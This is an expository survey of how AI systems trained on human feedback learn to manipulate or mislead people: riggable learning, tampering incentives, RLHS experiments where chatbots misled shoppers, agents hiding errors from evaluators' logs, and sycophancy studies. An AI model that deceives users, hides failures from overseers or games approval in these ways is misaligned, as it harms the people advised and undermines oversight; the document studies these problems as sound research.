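Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small simulated grid, using Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. An agent can walk to money, worth 10 points to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. It loses 0.1 points per move. The father is nearby and the mother is further away. An agent that asks neither of them gives both goals equal weight. The set policy is to go and ask the mother, so the experiment treats her answer as correct.

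| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the agent knows | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", as the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
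| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent behaves like the one that avoids its programmer. It also overrates itself most in this case, by 5 points. But the repair looks easier in the grid than it is, because the designers declared the mother's answer correct and gave the agent an accurate model of what she might say.

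### Defining and estimating that answer

If a robot's goal is defined as what a person says when asked, the definition must also specify how the robot asks and what it does beforehand. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* describes a robot that must find out whether to deliver to someone's home or office. Without those details in the definition, a robot that saves energy by delivering to the home will force the person to say "home" if it can.

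For Alice, the set policy might be that the assistant never discusses her health. This would prevent the soothing, but it would also prevent the assistant from telling her anything true and useful about her health. The designers could instead choose a policy of giving neutral information, but they would have to decide what counts as neutral.

The system has to estimate the answers to questions it didn't ask, because nobody observes them. Everitt and Hutter explain that this requires a model of how likely each answer is, given what the person really wants and what the system has done to her. The system can't learn this model from its data, because it never observes what she really wants, so the designers must supply it. If they make the expert and the fool equally credible, the system may consult both and average their answers. Their earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based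 Reinforcement Learners* (2018), adds that the set policy may never produce the information the system needs.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that designers would have to define a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. They also expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. This complicates plans to ask people later so that they can correct early mistakes, because allowing those corrections also allows rigging.

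### Planning without regard to later feedback

Everitt and Hutter also consider a system that plans by the goal it has inferred so far and assumes that later feedback will never change what it does, so it gains nothing from tampering with that feedback. The assumption is essential, because a system that predicted the change would try to prevent it. In a version of their game where the expert and the fool chase the agent, an agent that predicts the change runs away from both.

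Ignoring later feedback also has a drawback. The 2018 report describes a hypothetical system that has worked out that people condemn stealing, but whose reward model doesn't yet reflect this. The system will steal until somebody corrects it. A system that took the future correction into account might never start stealing.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats Everitt and colleagues' conditions for removing the incentive to tamper as established. *MONA* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it. In this analysis, a system has an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that can in turn affect its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control every later state and reward, but the theorem in *MONA* shows that its training method limits this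 incentive to the state and reward of the current step.

A system trained this way would gain nothing from asking a leading question now to get an easier goal later. But it would still have an incentive to control the overseer's approval of its current action. A reply that immediately won the overseer over would still be rewarded more, much as influencing Bob was when there was only one step.

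## Showing evaluators the outcome before they rate

One remedy for ratings that reward persuasive replies is to show evaluators the outcome of a reply before they rate it. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead simulated shoppers. They developed a training method based on this remedy, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

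In an earlier version of their paper, Liang and colleagues credited the benefit simply to delaying the feedback. But waiting for real consequences is slow, and some people who received bad advice would suffer for it before anyone could rate it, so RLHS simulates the consequences instead.

### How the training works

A user first consults the assistant, for instance about which of three televisions to buy, and then decides whether to buy one and which. A world model, which predicts what follows from an action, generates a plausible outcome of that decision. In the shopping task, the outcome is whether the television has the feature the user needed. The evaluator gives feedback only after seeing both the conversation and the outcome. In the main experiments, a single language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the evaluator and the world model.

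To give feedback, the simulated customer visits two stores, each with its own chatbot, and picks the one with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues trained assistants on these choices in two ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the assistant generates new replies and shifts towards those that score well under a preference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no preference model and makes the assistant more likely to give the preferred reply in each recorded pair. Ordinary RLHF uses the same methods, so the important difference is what the evaluator knows when choosing.

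### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation ends at time k. The value of the advice depends on what happens afterwards:

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; θ^H), summed over t = k, …, k + N.

Here the actions a_t are the user's, not the assistant's. N is the number of steps counted after the conversation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The user's preferences, θ^H, cover less than the evaluator's state θ in earlier formulas, because Liang and colleagues put the user's beliefs and moods in a separate variable, z^H.

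The foresight value is the utility the user expects when the conversation ends, given what she then believes. The hindsight value is the utility she can expect according to the world model. If EU(s, z^H; θ^H) is her expected utility starting from state s, then

foresight value = E[EU(s, z^H; θ^H)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs given z^H,

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z^H; θ^H)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs given z^W.

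The user's beliefs depend on everything the assistant has told her, while the world model's beliefs depend on its own internal state, z^W. Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that it doesn't affect the world model's beliefs.

Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having 8K resolution, and buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant reports the odds honestly, she expects −0.6 from buying, so she buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant persuades her that the chance is 90%, she expects 0.8 and buys. Exaggerating therefore scores 0.8 higher than honesty on foresight value. In hindsight, the purchase is worth −0.6 on average, so honesty scores 0.6 higher.

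The assistant's words still affect the hindsight value, but only by changing what the customer does. The exaggeration makes her buy the television but doesn't improve its resolution.

The argument assumes that people who rate early are rating the outcome they expect. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes people doing the same when they compare unfinished sequences of steps. They often prefer the sequence they expect to continue well, even when both have earned the same reward so far.

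### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. The assistant therefore has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. In the television example, if the world model puts the chance of 8K at 30%, exaggerating still earns −0.4, which is worse than 0.

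But if the world model puts the chance at 60%, a purchase earns 0.2 on average, and the assistant gains by talking the customer into it. Because the simulation is separate from the conversation, the assistant can't cause this error by what it says, which removes one reason to mislead people. Training can still lead it to recommend whatever the world model already overrates, and to mislead people into choosing it.

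Developers trying to make the world model more realistic could introduce such errors. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model whose probabilities were close to the truth and trained it further on comparisons between descriptions of outcomes. Bradley-Terry is the standard formula for turning such comparisons into scores, and it is commonly used in RLHF. Although the judge was truthful, the training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situation described. In a robot task, this made the robot hold back from safe pushes. Training directly on outcomes misplaced at most 1.4 points.

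### How far ahead the evaluator must see

Even a perfect simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes when an evaluator compares two policies. The difference in utility over the first N steps lies within

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. This is the most that all the missing steps could add or subtract. If γ is 0.9 and rewards span a range of 2, the error is at most about 2.2 points at N = 20 and 0.09 at N = 50. For comparison, two policies could differ by at most 20 points over an unlimited future.

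A second result applies this limit to an evaluator who makes mistakes. In the usual model of such an evaluator, the probability of choosing the better option is σ(βd), where d is the difference in utility, β measures how consistent the evaluator is, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose β and d are both 1. An evaluator who could see the whole future would choose the better option 73% of the time. At N = 50, the figure must lie between 71% and 75%. At N = 20, it could be anywhere from 23% to 96%, so the evaluator could choose the worse option more often than not.

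The limit shrinks this fast because a discount factor of 0.9 gives a reward fifty steps away about half a percent of its full weight. With γ at 0.99, the error at N = 50 could be as large as 120, and the evaluator would need to see more than 750 steps to bring the limit down to 0.09. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first day, but the effects of Alice's diet might take years to appear. Discounting those effects heavily lowers the limit only by giving less weight to her later health. The limit also covers only the steps the evaluator doesn't see, so errors in the simulation would add to it.

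### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in an online marketplace and in two similar tasks, recommending restaurants and advising people on online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the table of features, and some entries in it were blank, such as a television's resolution.

The utility scale already described runs from −1 to 1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 scores 0.77.

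The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. With "partial hindsight", the evaluator learned whether the purchased item met the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", the evaluator had full information, including about the options the customer had turned down. The table shows the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
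|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under PPO, partial hindsight raised true utility by 0.89 points but more than halved the satisfaction rating. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have kept the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, which did customers more harm. Immediate feedback also did more damage under PPO than under DPO. One likely reason is that PPO repeatedly generates new replies and scores them with the preference model, which gives it more chances to find misleading replies that score well.

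An average of 0.18 is still low. Customers did a little better than if they had bought nothing, but buying the cheapest suitable item, when one was available, would have scored 1.

In the third row, Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, to test whether the world model needs to be strong. Its simulations were less accurate than the 70B model's, but true utility still reached 0.12. This supports the claim that rough simulations can help, at least when the question is as narrow as whether a television has 8K resolution.

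In the restaurant and course tasks, Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised utility substantially.

Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on tasks that test whether models make things up was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The hindsight-trained model also refused 71% of requests for private information, up from 62% before training. Its tendency to change answers to suit the user's preferences stayed about the same.

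A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the effects of training on immediate feedback by varying the information the assistant had about the cheapest item in each scenario. When the assistant had no information on whether the item had the requested feature, training raised the share of replies claiming that the feature was present from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's own probability estimates suggested that it could still judge the facts after training but reported them less faithfully.

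The trained model's half-truths also did more harm. After adjusting for other kinds of misleading language, a reply that misled with literally true statements lowered the customer's utility by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The follow-up did not repeat the tests on models trained with hindsight.

### Results with people

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 people recruited online, giving each person one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy.

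Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Liang and colleagues used the returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
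| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same for both assistants, although the one trained without hindsight left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. Once the buyers knew what they had bought, its average rating fell by more than a point, while the rating of the assistant trained with hindsight stayed about the same. People who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher immediate ratings also tended to have got better results. Liang and colleagues found no significant link between immediate ratings and results for the other assistant.

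The study's large differences may make two weaknesses easy to miss. The assistants' replies were written in advance, so the results rest on ten shopping situations, however many people went through each one. Participants also shopped for something that met a requirement someone else had set, and they didn't spend their own money. They could find out that a television failed the requirement, but not that they didn't much care about 8K resolution after all.

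A separate check compared the simulated evaluator with thirty participants on each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched theirs 95% of the time. This is encouraging for shopping, but ten majority votes are a small sample, and a language model may predict people less well when they judge advice about their health or marriage.

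### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Hindsight helps only to the extent that evaluators can see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens. In one of its examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log of the agent's work. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may not have tried to install it, or may have hidden a failed installation. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a log that doesn't mention the package above one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide its errors.

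Lang and colleagues compare J(π), the true expected reward of a policy π, with J_obs(π), the reward that the evaluator would estimate from the log. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the reward and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it, then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Ordinary RLHF looks for the policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose it finds a policy that is worse than the truly best policy but looks better. Its J is lower and its J_obs is higher, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher, which means the evaluator either overestimates this policy more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible.

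Suspicious evaluators don't solve the problem, because they can lead the agent to overjustify its work. In another example, the log doesn't record a successful installation by default. If the evaluator takes the missing entry to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read.

Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from this one because their users misjudge what will happen, not what has already happened. But a person rating in hindsight also sees only part of the outcome, so the same reasoning should apply to her. One failure in the RLHS paper fits this description. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and a third was listed without that information. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 dishwasher met her requirement,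 and she bought it. In hindsight, she would see that the racks were adjustable, but not that she could have saved $180.

Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher, but outside a simulation people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so the second rating would not have penalized an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase.

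Developers could also try to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could show how much the evaluator minded the suppression.

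Their analysis assumes that an agent affects what evaluators see only by changing the world. They mention a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. RLHS would fail in the same way if the assistant reported its own results, because it could then exaggerate the outcome as easily as the forecast.

### Training on outcomes that actually happened

Using real outcomes avoids the errors of simulated ones. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains language models to predict events such as elections and court decisions, and scores the predictions once the results are public. The training made the models more accurate and their stated probabilities more reliable. A model's answer doesn't affect these events, so the model can raise its score only by predicting better. Advice is harder to score this way, because its results depend on what the person does with it.

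Companies that want to train on such results first have to learn what they were. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on companies to offer an optional chatbot mode trained for users' long-term well-being, using signals such as reduced regret and progress towards goals. They also explain why companies have not done this. A platform rarely finds out whether a conversation changed what somebody did, and following up takes effort. If it learns of an outcome weeks later, it is hard to tell which of many replies led to it. Companies then tend to train on whatever signal is plentiful, usually approval in the moment.

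Researchers who train AI agents on long tasks face the same problem of assigning credit. *RELACE* (2026) compares how likely a model is to take each of its actions with and without information about how the task ended, to estimate how much each action contributed. The paper also calls this "hindsight", but no person judges anything afterward, and the final reward comes from the task.

Luck is another difficulty, because good advice can turn out badly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) controls for luck in a simulated business by restoring it to a saved morning between day 60 and day 85 and running four continuations from there. All four have the same history and the same random events, so any difference in profit comes from the decisions made. Nobody can rerun Alice's year with different advice, so a developer would need many users in similar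 situations to average out the luck. Such users are easier to find among people buying televisions than among people deciding whether to leave a job.

An easier option is to ask people to think about the long term when they choose between replies. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) did this with pairs of replies to personal questions, one from an ordinary model and one from a model trained to act less like an oracle. The results suggest that current models suit people's immediate preferences and may serve goals such as self-discovery and independent reasoning less well. But the participants didn't see what either reply would lead to, so they still had to predict the long-term effects.

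### Why the theory doesn't cover changed preferences

The evidence for RLHS comes from small models, and simulated customers supplied all the training feedback. The outcomes were facts that anyone could check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Advice about a career or a friendship seldom has such a checkable result, and two people could disagree about whether the same simulated future went well.

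The theory is more limited, because it uses the same user preferences, θ^H, in the foresight value and the hindsight value, and the conversation can't change them. Lang and colleagues likewise assume an evaluator with a fixed reward function. The results therefore apply to an assistant that misleads people about what will happen, not to one that changes what they want. If Alice's assistant had told her that fast food was harmless, an accurate simulation of her next blood test would show her that this was false. But she could read the same blood test and still give the assistant the highest rating if it had taught her not to mind the harm.

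## A better-informed judge or a changed one

A person's later rating can be higher because she has learned new facts or because her standards have changed, as Alice's do once she no longer minds the harm. Waiting for hindsight makes sense if new facts cause the rise, but if changed standards cause it, waiting only gives the system more time to change them.

Suppose an assistant advises Dana to turn down a promotion. She does, and rates the advice 3 out of 5 that day and 5 out of 5 a year later. The table gives four possible reasons for the higher rating.

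| | Her standards are the same | Her standards have changed |
|---|---|---|
| **She has learned nothing new** | She was tired and irritable when she gave the first rating. | She always knew how much pay she was giving up. After a year of hearing from the assistant that ambition is shallow, she no longer minds. |
| **She has learned something new** | The colleague who took the job tells her that it means working every weekend. Dana always wanted her weekends free. | She spent her free weekends learning the cello. She now knows what playing is like and cares about it more than her career. |

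A developer who looks only at the ratings sees the same two-point rise in all four cases, and training on the later rating would reward them all equally. The theory behind RLHS assumes fixed preferences, so it applies to what Dana learns from her colleague but not to her year of conversations about ambition. The evaluator term calculated for Bob doesn't distinguish the cases either, because it includes changes in beliefs as well as changes in values.

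Sometimes nobody can divide the rise between the two causes. Suppose Dana first thought the promotion would leave her weekends free, but didn't care whether it did. She then learns that it wouldn't, and also comes to care about her weekends. The new fact alone would have left her rating at 3, because lost weekends wouldn't have bothered her. The new standard alone would also have left it at 3, because she would still have thought the job left her weekends free. Together they raise it to 5. If we count the changes one at a time, whichever we count second gets credit for both points.

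### What a rating mixes together

Methods that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that people have full information and choose what they want, apart from some random error. Carroll and colleagues point out that such methods can mistake errors for preferences. They might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, because a player who wanted to lose could make the same moves. They might also infer that someone who gives in to a donut after saying she didn't want one wanted it all along.

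Alice's ratings are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose she scores a meal by its taste, T, minus the harm she expects from it, h, multiplied by how much she minds harm, w:

score = T − w × h.

With T = 5, h = 4 and w = 1, she gives a burger 1 point. If the assistant convinces her that burgers do half as much harm as she thought, she gives the burger 3 points. She also gives it 3 if the assistant doesn't change that belief but teaches her to care half as much about harm.

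The developer could tell her that the correct value of h is 4 and ask her to score the burger again. If she goes back to 1, only her belief had changed. If she stays at 3, either she minds harm less or she doesn't believe the correction. Asking her how much harm she now expects would help the developer tell which.

Carroll and colleagues mention a related objective that scores everything as the person would if her beliefs were correct. For Alice, this fixes h at 4. The assistant then gains nothing by misinforming her, but it can still raise the score from 1 to 3 by halving w. The developer would also need to measure w separately from everything else that affects her ratings, and Carroll and colleagues cite earlier results that learning people's biases is impossible in general.

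Correcting a belief also requires someone who can state the missing fact. A person who dislikes olives at first but loves them after the twentieth has learned how olives taste to her now. Nobody could have told her this at the start, because it wasn't true yet. She learned it by coming to like them, so her knowledge and her taste changed together. Dana's cello is a similar case, and some experiences change a person far more than learning an instrument does.

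A test can therefore show whether Dana's rating depends on a fact somebody can tell her, but not whether her standards changed for the better. To find out whether the assistant changed them, researchers need to compare her with people who had a different assistant or none.

### Whom people want to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

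Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. But the reported counts suggest that the conversations with strangers account for most of it. The share choosing AI rose only slightly among people who talked to the AI, from about 68% to 70.1%, while it fell from about 62% to 45.5% among those who talked to a stranger.

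Some of this looks like learning. People who had asked for a human but got the AI ended up rating its emotional support as highly as people who chose the AI had rated it beforehand. Strangers also proved less judgmental than participants had expected. Someone who wants a supportive, non-judgmental listener could change her choice on this evidence without changing what she wants.

But earlier preferences also affected the ratings. Participants rated the AI clearly above a human partner only if they had chosen the AI. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in the AI's replies, and the scores didn't differ significantly between people who had chosen the AI and people who hadn't. So the difference in ratings probably came from the participants.

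A longer study, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
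|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone used the AI, so the study doesn't show how people would have changed without it. But because the researchers assigned topics at random, the differences between the groups suggest that the topic mattered. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, though those already inclined to confide in it may have prompted more validation.

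Discovering that ChatGPT is a good listener would explain why more people would choose it, but it explains less well why fewer would choose a human, since people could say yes to both and their friends were presumably as good at listening as before. Participants may have come to expect something different from a listener, or needed their friends less once they had somewhere else to talk. The study recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they confided in afterwards. It also enrolled 2,539 people but ended up with 981, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

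### Satisfaction with human company

A study of flattering AI comes closer to isolating a change in standards. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. All three AIs were GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with an AI were to have twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

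At the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI (an average of 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend measurably less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. But participants with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, while the gap for those with the sycophantic AI was only 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. Their explanation is that the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which participants judged other people.

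The effect is small, and the researchers had registered satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. Participants' standards also may not have changed. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice, and participants reported stronger intentions to follow it. If they did follow it, their friends may have started treating them worse, and their lower satisfaction would accurately reflect that. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict. That result is evidence against one version of this explanation, but the experiment didn't test the effects of acting on bad advice for three weeks.

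Participants' ratings of the AI also changed. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic and neutral AIs felt increasingly understood by them. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the AI couldn't draw on earlier ones, and the change was probably in the participants. They may have grown used to the AI or learned how to explain themselves to it.

In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each type of AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. A developer that kept whichever version people immediately preferred would have kept the one that left users less satisfied with human company.

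### Changed decisions without changed ratings

An AI can also change what someone decides without affecting how she rates it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, so it argued for different rankings with different people, using the same data.

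For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about them, such as their job, income, household and values. These participants changed their ranking 59.2% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each ranking was from the AI's by adding up how many places each company would have to move for the two to match. Personal arguments roughly doubled the odds of greater movement towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style of speaking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

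Participants who heard personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more. But they didn't rate it detectably higher or lower on correctness, quality, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, and they were about as willing to use it again. With 240 participants, the study could have missed a small difference. Even so, a developer who relied on these ratings to detect undue influence would have seen almost no sign of it.

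Everyone had the same facts about the companies, so new facts can't explain the extra movement. The AI might have helped people see how those facts related to their own lives, which would be a reasonable way to apply standards they already held. But it would have used the same technique to support the opposite ranking, so moving towards its ranking wasn't evidence of a better decision.

### Revealing a hidden incentive

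Researchers can directly test whether people's approval of advice depended on not knowing something about the adviser by telling them and asking them to rate the same advice again. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, did this with 488 people who asked an AI for advice on an everyday question. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their money. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM began pointing out the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives after the AI's third reply. The other 250 saw no warnings.

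Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement on their topic was. People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting, while people with warnings moved 3.3. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so higher confidence didn't distinguish people the AI had persuaded from those who had largely resisted it.

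Everyone then rated the advice, learned what the AI's hidden incentive had been, and rated the advice again. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| The advice was… | No warnings, before the reveal | No warnings, after | Warnings, before the reveal | Warnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
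| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Something they planned to act on | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The advice was the same both times, so the drop suggests that people had approved of it partly because they didn't know why the AI gave it. It also suggests that they still objected to manipulation, since otherwise learning the reason would hardly have mattered to them.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A researcher who tells participants that an AI manipulated them invites lower ratings, and accurate advice is still accurate when the motive behind it is bad, so some ratings may have fallen too far. The study had no group that rated the advice twice without learning of any incentive, or that learned of a harmless one, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the hidden incentive itself.

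After the reveal, both groups knew about the incentive, yet people who had seen no warnings still rated the advice higher on every positive measure. For example, they rated its helpfulness 4.09, against 3.29 among people who had seen warnings. Smith and colleagues conclude that the warnings affected trust in a way the reveal didn't erase. The people without warnings may also have started from the higher ratings they had just given and adjusted from there. And the two groups' conversations were different, because the AI had instructions to back off when people resisted.

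Smith and colleagues didn't ask about the belief again after revealing the motive, so nobody knows how much of the 15.3-point shift remained. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, correcting the false claims reversed the change in belief. Revealing a motive is a weaker correction, because it gives people a reason to doubt the claims without telling them which ones are false.

A rating that doesn't drop after a reveal could mean that the advice was good whatever the motive behind it. It could also mean that the person already suspected the motive. The group with warnings had less to learn from the reveal, and its ratings changed significantly less on three of the five measures. The person may also not believe the reveal, or may no longer mind the motive.

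Outside an experiment, somebody has to discover the incentive before revealing it. DISARM's warnings used the AI's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for the tactics in the text alone, its results hardly matched those of human annotators. Alice's assistant had no secret instructions to discover, but its developers could tell her that training had rewarded it for keeping her satisfied, and that this was why it soothed her worries. She might well rate it 5 out of 5 again, because being satisfied is now what she wants from it.

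## What people remember of an experience

Later ratings can mislead even when a person knows all the facts and her standards haven't changed, because she rates the experience from memory. After buying a television, a customer can check whether it has 8K resolution, but she has to rely on memory for how tedious the conversation in the shop was and how long it lasted.

### Experienced and remembered utility

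Economists usually infer what something is worth to people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that choices can be a poor guide to how things feel. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses, and an economist going by his choices would conclude that the two are equally good.

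Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode is moment by moment, summed over its length. If u(t) is how the person feels at time t, with good feelings above zero and bad ones below, then for an episode of length T

experienced utility = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges an episode to have been. Researchers can measure it by asking for an overall rating afterwards, and experienced utility by asking people how they feel every minute or so during the episode.

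Kahneman and colleagues derive the sum from a few conditions. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad must leave the total unchanged. Making any moment better must never lower the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after it. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, anyone who accepts these conditions must rank episodes by

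∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never decreases and is 0 for a neutral moment. It is needed because people may know that a pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 7 without knowing whether the difference is as large as that between 2 and 3. If such differences are meaningful, v drops out and the plain sum is enough.

The order of the moments therefore doesn't matter. Extra pain also can't improve an episode, because adding a neutral minute leaves the total unchanged and making that minute painful can't raise it.

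Order seems to matter in ordinary life, since a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the morning's effect already shows in how the walk feels, so the sum includes it. They also assume that the person's scale stays the same, and they recommend the sum only where somebody has already decided that how an experience feels is what matters. That is reasonable for a painful medical procedure, but the sum wouldn't help much with Alice, because being soothed feels good and her assistant would score well on experienced utility until her health began to fail.

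### The peak-end rule

People looking back on an episode don't seem to add up its moments. According to the peak-end rule, their overall rating is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one:

remembered utility ≈ (u_peak + u_end) / 2.

This formula doesn't include the length of the episode. Duration neglect is the finding that length has little or no effect of its own on how people rate an episode afterwards.

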